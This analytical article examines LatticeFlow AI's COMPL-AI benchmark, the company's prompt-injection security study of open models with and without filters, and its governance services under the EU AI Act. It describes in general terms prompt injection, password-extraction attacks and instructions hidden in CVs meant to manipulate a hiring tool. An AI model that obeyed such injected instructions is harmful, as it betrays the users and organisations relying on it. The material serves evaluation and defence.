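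These findings matter to anyone using the two models, which had nearly 400,000 downloads. They are limited evidence about the full R1, a much larger network with its own design and training. The distilled models are retrained versions of Llama and Qwen, and DeepSeek's extra training may have weakened the safeguards that Meta and Alibaba had built in. R1 never had those safeguards, and it may resist attacks better or worse than the distilled models do. Assessing its resistance requires testing R1 itself. ITPro cites a separate test by the technology company Cisco in which malicious prompts succeeded against DeepSeek's model every time.

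### What a score can show about compliance

The paper describes COMPL-AI as "not an official auditing software" and states that its scores cannot be turned into verdicts until official standards exist. It concludes that no popular model complied with the Act, mainly because developers had disclosed too little about training and data, which is a separate matter from the benchmark scores. Much of the publicity nevertheless treated the scores as legal findings. Reuters' *Exclusive-EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls* (2024), for example, reported that prominent models were "falling short of European regulations".

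LatticeFlow contributed to the confusion. The COMPL-AI paper says its main objective was to let developers assess their own models, "and not to present a public leaderboard", but by December 2024 the company was hosting an "EU AI Act Compliance Leaderboard" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

Even a perfect test of a model would not show how the finished product behaves. A bank's chatbot may include filters, access controls and human reviewers, and Article 15 applies to the whole high-risk system. Guldimann and colleagues tested models alone because they had no access to the rest of the system. A bad result is still a useful warning. If a model easily reveals its password, for example, the software around it needs to guard against that. Good results are a less reliable guide to the product, because connecting a model to email or customer records creates new ways to attack it.

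The duties also differ between models. COMPL-AI tests each model against the combined duties for all categories, and its overall score does not account for which duties apply to that model. The suite does label each requirement so that users can pick out those that apply to them. Robustness and cyberattack resilience, for instance, concern only high-risk systems and models with systemic risk. Mistral-7B is unlikely to count as a systemic risk, so its 0.40 would matter legally only if someone used it in a high-risk system.

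The COMPL-AI paper justifies its simple averages by noting that the Act never ranks one requirement above another. This is reasonable, but the scores still depend on whether the requirements are grouped by principle before averaging. Without the grouping, GPT-4 Turbo falls from 0.84 to 0.81 and Mistral-7B from 0.72 to 0.68. The ranking also changes, since Yi-34B beats Mixtral-8x7B, a larger Mistral model, by 0.75 to 0.74 with the grouping but loses by 0.68 to 0.69 without it. Differences of a few hundredths are therefore no basis for choosing a model.

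Quériaux and colleagues, most of whom work at the French bank BNP Paribas, built a dashboard on COMPL-AI's requirements. The first version had fixed requirements and weights, so they had to issue a new release after every dispute about a weight. Users can now change both. In one review, a colleague asked for the basis of a score of 0.50 for disclosing that the model was an AI. An engineer had to search a 209-line log to find that the score was based on ten answers. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

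In a small trial, ten of the bank's staff, nearly all AI researchers, answered 42 of 60 questions about an evaluation correctly with the dashboard, against 27 with the raw files. But only three correctly counted how many tests had run when using the dashboard, against seven with the files, because the summary scores made gaps in the testing harder to see.

### Ageing benchmarks and the second version

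Public benchmarks are especially prone to data leakage, because developers can train models on the questions by accident or on purpose. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) raise this problem and a broader one, that benchmarks leave some risks untested. They used a language model, checked against human judgements, to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the risks listed in the EU's Code of Practice, which guides providers of general-purpose models. Three of the six benchmarks are also in COMPL-AI. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned false statements and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

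Prandi and colleagues concluded that public benchmarks alone are not enough evidence of compliance. They did not assess COMPL-AI, and their sample of six benchmarks was small and left out coding tests. But none of COMPL-AI's 27 original tests covers those three abilities either. Guldimann and colleagues had already conceded that their suite inherited the limits of existing benchmarks and had only a few tests for each requirement.

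The developers at ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since begun to rebuild COMPL-AI. According to the project's public code repository, the second version is based on Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. By March 2026 it had harder exams and a test in which models repair faults in real software. A new requirement, "societal alignment", covers honesty and factual accuracy. The developers also plan to cover the safety chapter of the Code of Practice.

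The list of tests no longer includes any for privacy, copyright or traceability. The 2024 models had all scored close to 1 or exactly 0 in these areas, so the scores carried almost no information, but without these tests the suite no longer checks some of the Act's clearest requirements.

Users can run the new version on current models, including closed ones accessed over the internet, but they cannot use it to measure progress since 2024. The developers warn against comparing scores between the two versions, even where a benchmark has kept its name, because they have changed how some tests work. In multiple-choice tests, for example, the first version often took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, while the second has the model write out its answer.

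## AI governance software and services (2024–2026)

COMPL-AI is free to use, so LatticeFlow makes money from related work, such as testing clients' systems and explaining the results. This work is part of AI governance, the rules and checks that determine which AI systems an organisation uses and who is responsible for them. In 2024, shortly before releasing COMPL-AI, the company partnered with the Swiss arm of the auditing and consulting firm KPMG, which wanted to add technical tests to its advice on AI risk.

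The Swiss innovation agency, Innosuisse, then granted the company about USD 3 million, slightly more than it had raised in its first investment round. According to LatticeFlow AI, the agency chose 33 of 373 applications. The grant was for a platform that links governance frameworks (laws, standards and regulators' guidelines) to technical tests.

### Open models with and without a filter

In 2025 the company launched AI Insights, a service that evaluates language models for businesses. On 23 September 2025 it published *Open GenAI Models Proven Secure for Enterprise Adoption, New Evaluation Shows*, a security study produced with SambaNova, which sells computing services for running open models. The study tested five open models against attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that makes a model ignore its instructions. LatticeFlow tested each model alone and then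 with a guardrail that filtered out suspicious prompts before they reached the model, and scored each setup by the share of attacks that failed.

| Model | Score without filter | Score with filter |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.8% | 98.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.8% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.3% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 61.3% | 99.4% |

The first row gives a result for the full R1, whereas the company's DeepSeek test of early 2025 covered only small distilled versions. R1 blocked 1.8% of attacks without a filter and 98.6% with one. The headline figure, a jump "from 1.8% to 99.6%", combines R1's starting score with Qwen's final one.

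The filter provides nearly all of the protection. If it missed 1.4% of attacks, and each model resisted those as often as it resists attacks in general, R1 would score 98.6%, Maverick 99.1% and Qwen 99.4%, all close to the reported figures. A company that puts a good filter in front of its model can worry less about which of the five it chooses, at least for attacks of the kind tested.

Two months earlier, LatticeFlow AI's *Cybersecurity Guardrails Assessment Methodology* (2025) had described how the company tests filters. The attacks came from a public collection and were of the same password-guarding kind as those in COMPL-AI. To measure how often a filter blocks innocent users, the testers drew 5,400 harmless prompts from eight public datasets. They listed the 15 filters they tested and most of their settings, so an outside researcher could repeat much of the work.

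The September announcement is harder to check because it identifies neither the filter nor the set of attacks. The unfiltered scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. Qwen3-32B stopped about 25% of attacks in the July document but 56.3% in September. That difference is larger than the gap between Qwen and Maverick in the September table, so the ranking of the unprotected models could easily change under another test.

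"Proven secure" is too strong for any such result. The study tested robustness but did not certify it, and attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of success, as a score of 99.4% suggests, an attacker would have about a 70% chance of getting through at least once in 200 attempts.

Filters can also block harmless prompts. The company reported that "quality of service" stayed above 98%, which in the July document means that the filter let through at least 98% of harmless prompts. If a bank's staff sent 10,000 prompts a day and ten were attacks, a filter that wrongly blocked 2% of harmless prompts would raise about 200 false alarms a day to catch those ten.

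The announcement also claims that the protected open models outperformed closed ones, but it contains no scores for closed models. SambaNova had a commercial interest in this conclusion and now advertises its platform with the study's figure of "up to 99.6%".

### From separate tests to one platform

In January 2026, during the World Economic Forum in Davos, LatticeFlow AI announced that it had bought AI Sonar, a Dublin company whose software looks for "shadow AI", such as chatbots that employees use without approval. Such use is common, and a firm can test only the AI systems it knows about. Berry (2026) explains in an admiring article, *The Industry's First End-to-End, Evidence-Based AI Governance Platform*, that the software searches a firm's cloud services and its own computers, lists the AI systems it finds and links them to the business processes that use them.

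Early in 2026 the company also published a testing guide for banks with Unique AI, a Swiss company that makes AI software for finance. The two firms translated principles from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, into technical assessments. They tried the guide on Unique AI's investment assistant, checking its explainability, monitoring, robustness and repeatability. The firms' term "FINMA-aligned" does not mean that the regulator approved the product. Later in the first half of the year, LatticeFlow partnered with the German software company SAP.

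On 30 April 2026 LatticeFlow AI (2026) opened AI Atlas, a public registry that links the requirements of governance frameworks to tests. The first entries included Article 15 of the EU AI Act, FINMA's guidance and lists of common security risks published by OWASP, a software-security organisation. By 15 July, when LatticeFlow AI (2026) launched its full platform, Atlas covered more than 40 frameworks. The platform combines AI Sonar, which searches for AI systems, with testing and risk reports. LatticeFlow named SAP, the energy company Axpo and Unique AI among its users.

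The announcements of the security study, Atlas and the platform quote co-founder Tsankov, not Vechev. At the July launch, Tsankov said that AI governance "has long lacked a technical foundation". He proposes attaching a test to each requirement, and a tool that scores job applications shows how this can work. Article 15, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, requires high-risk systems to be suitably robust and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The numbers in this example are invented.

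| Step | What happens for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Clause | Article 15 demands robustness and consistent performance |
| Control | Harmless differences in wording must not change who gets an interview |
| Test | Engineers score 500 applications, reword them, score them again and count the changed decisions |
| Result | 30 decisions change, which is 6% |
| Report | The platform compares 6% with a chosen limit and rates the risk |
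| Renewal | The test runs again when the model, the data or the known threats change |

The last step is the main advantage over a yearly audit. If an update to the model raised the figure from 6% to 12%, the firm would find out before many applicants were harmed. A rise from 6% to 7% would mean only five more changed decisions and could be chance.

The limit is the weak point because Article 15 doesn't set one and leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in the article's rules on both subjects. Until official standards set a limit, someone has to decide whether 6% is acceptable, and software cannot derive the answer from the law.

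### Article 15 applied to a hiring tool

LatticeFlow has carried out an assessment of this kind for PastaHR, whose JobFit software screens job candidates. LatticeFlow AI's *Control AI Risk under the EU AI Act* describes what the testers examined:

- **Consistency:** whether JobFit judges candidates with different profiles in a consistent way.
- **Robustness:** whether its judgement holds when the language or the form of the input varies.
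- **Security:** whether a candidate can manipulate it, for instance with instructions hidden in a CV.
- **Feedback:** whether its own earlier results distort later ones.

These questions are sensible and, unlike COMPL-AI's tests, concern the finished product. But the published account contains no scores, sample sizes or limits, and LatticeFlow offers the full assessment as a separate document. The company concludes that JobFit "meets EU AI Act requirements for high-risk AI systems". Even excellent results could not support that conclusion, because Article 15 is only one of the requirements. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) lists others, including technical documentation, logging and openness towards employees.

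A tool like JobFit almost certainly falls into the high-risk category. European Commission guidance lists scoring applicants' answers as an example of a high-risk use. Lawyers writing in Thomson Reuters' *Workplace AI* (2026) add that a system may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, as long as its ranking or score influences the outcome.

However, PastaHR has gained time to comply. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May the EU's negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, according to Signato's *EU AI Act · Hiring & HR*. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, the reference guide *EU AI Act* (2026) gives a date of 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The deal still had to be published in the EU's Official Journal. By July, the lawyers writing for Thomson Reuters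 were advising employers on how to prepare for the new deadline.

Under that timetable, makers of hiring tools still have about a year from December 2026 before the main duties apply. The delay does not affect the Act's bans on certain practices or its requirement that staff understand the AI they use. In June, Morgan Lewis described both as already in force.

In 2025, LatticeFlow joined the debate about delaying the EU AI Act with an article, *What to Pause, and What to Push*. The title suggests that the company wanted to postpone some parts of the Act and press ahead with others. A delay gives LatticeFlow's customers less reason to hurry, but the breadth of Atlas offers some protection, since a Swiss bank, for example, has to satisfy FINMA even if the Act is delayed.

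### How independent the assessments are

LatticeFlow helps define compliance in measurable terms, sells the assessments and calls itself independent. This creates a conflict of interest, because the company gains when its interpretation becomes the accepted one and when paying clients are satisfied with their results. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, an article on COMPL-AI, points out that LatticeFlow has no legal standing to interpret the Act. Yet LatticeFlow AI's *Turn Regulations into Evidence-Based Compliance* promises customers "hard evidence to prove compliance".

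In 2025, LatticeFlow AI published *Is Swiss LLM Ready for Enterprise Adoption?*, which it called the "first independent evaluation" of a new Swiss language model. The company found the model ready for the EU AI Act. ETH Zurich, Vechev and Krause's university, was one of the model's developers. These ties don't make the result wrong, but an evaluator that has them is not independent in the ordinary sense.

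Clients' control over publication adds a further bias. A company whose product did badly has little reason to appear in a customer story, so the published assessments would look better than average even if every assessment were scrupulous. By contrast, the client for the early traffic-sign study was a public authority, and the published report included the embarrassing result for stickers.

The strongest answer to the objection is that outsiders can check part of the work. COMPL-AI's code is open, and the BNP Paribas dashboard shows that others can build on the framework. Anyone can read the frameworks and controls in Atlas and dispute LatticeFlow's interpretation of a clause. When Atlas launched, the company said this openness removed the need for "proprietary interpretations or gated methodologies".

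LatticeFlow AI's *A Continuously Updated Public AI Framework Registry* explains that the company's commercial platform runs the ready-made tests, including two for the bias and security of candidate screening, and helps turn the results into risk decisions. An outsider can criticise the choice of controls without paying, but must use the platform or build an equivalent test to check a score. A client could reduce the conflict of interest by agreeing on the limits in advance and publishing the full results, whatever they are.

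### Political bias in Chinese models

On 16 September 2026, LatticeFlow AI's *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026) announced a benchmark for political bias, a risk that technical security tests do not cover. The company called the benchmark "the first independent framework to measure political bias in AI models" and reported that this bias had intensified. Eight days later it introduced a managed service for controlling AI risk, again selling help with a problem it had measured itself.

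The claim to be first is doubtful. In March 2026, *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* had already presented a dataset of 36,000 prompts, in English and Chinese, that ask models to write about 60 political issues. On issues related to China, the language of the prompt mattered more than whether the model was American or Chinese. A test in English alone could therefore make a Chinese model look much more neutral than it would seem to its Chinese-speaking users.

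Chinese rules give good reason to expect some bias. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, Chinese laboratories must register their services before launch and keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. By November 2025, 611 AI services had registered.

But the effect varies between models. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. He varied the language and the information the models had about the user, and scored the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). Some Chinese models openly criticised the Chinese government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights.

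The definition of bias also affects the score. Ozerov counts agreement with official Chinese positions as a pro-China lean, so a true statement that matches an official position could raise a model's score. To show that bias has grown, as LatticeFlow claims, a tester also has to ask older and newer models the same questions and score them the same way, because different questions alone could change the results.

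On 29 October LatticeFlow AI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro Breaks the Chinese AI Bias Pattern. But There's a Catch*, a follow-up on a new Chinese model. Such an exception fits Ozerov's mixed results. It also means that a business cannot judge a model's politics by its country of origin and should test it in the languages its users speak and on the subjects they will ask about.
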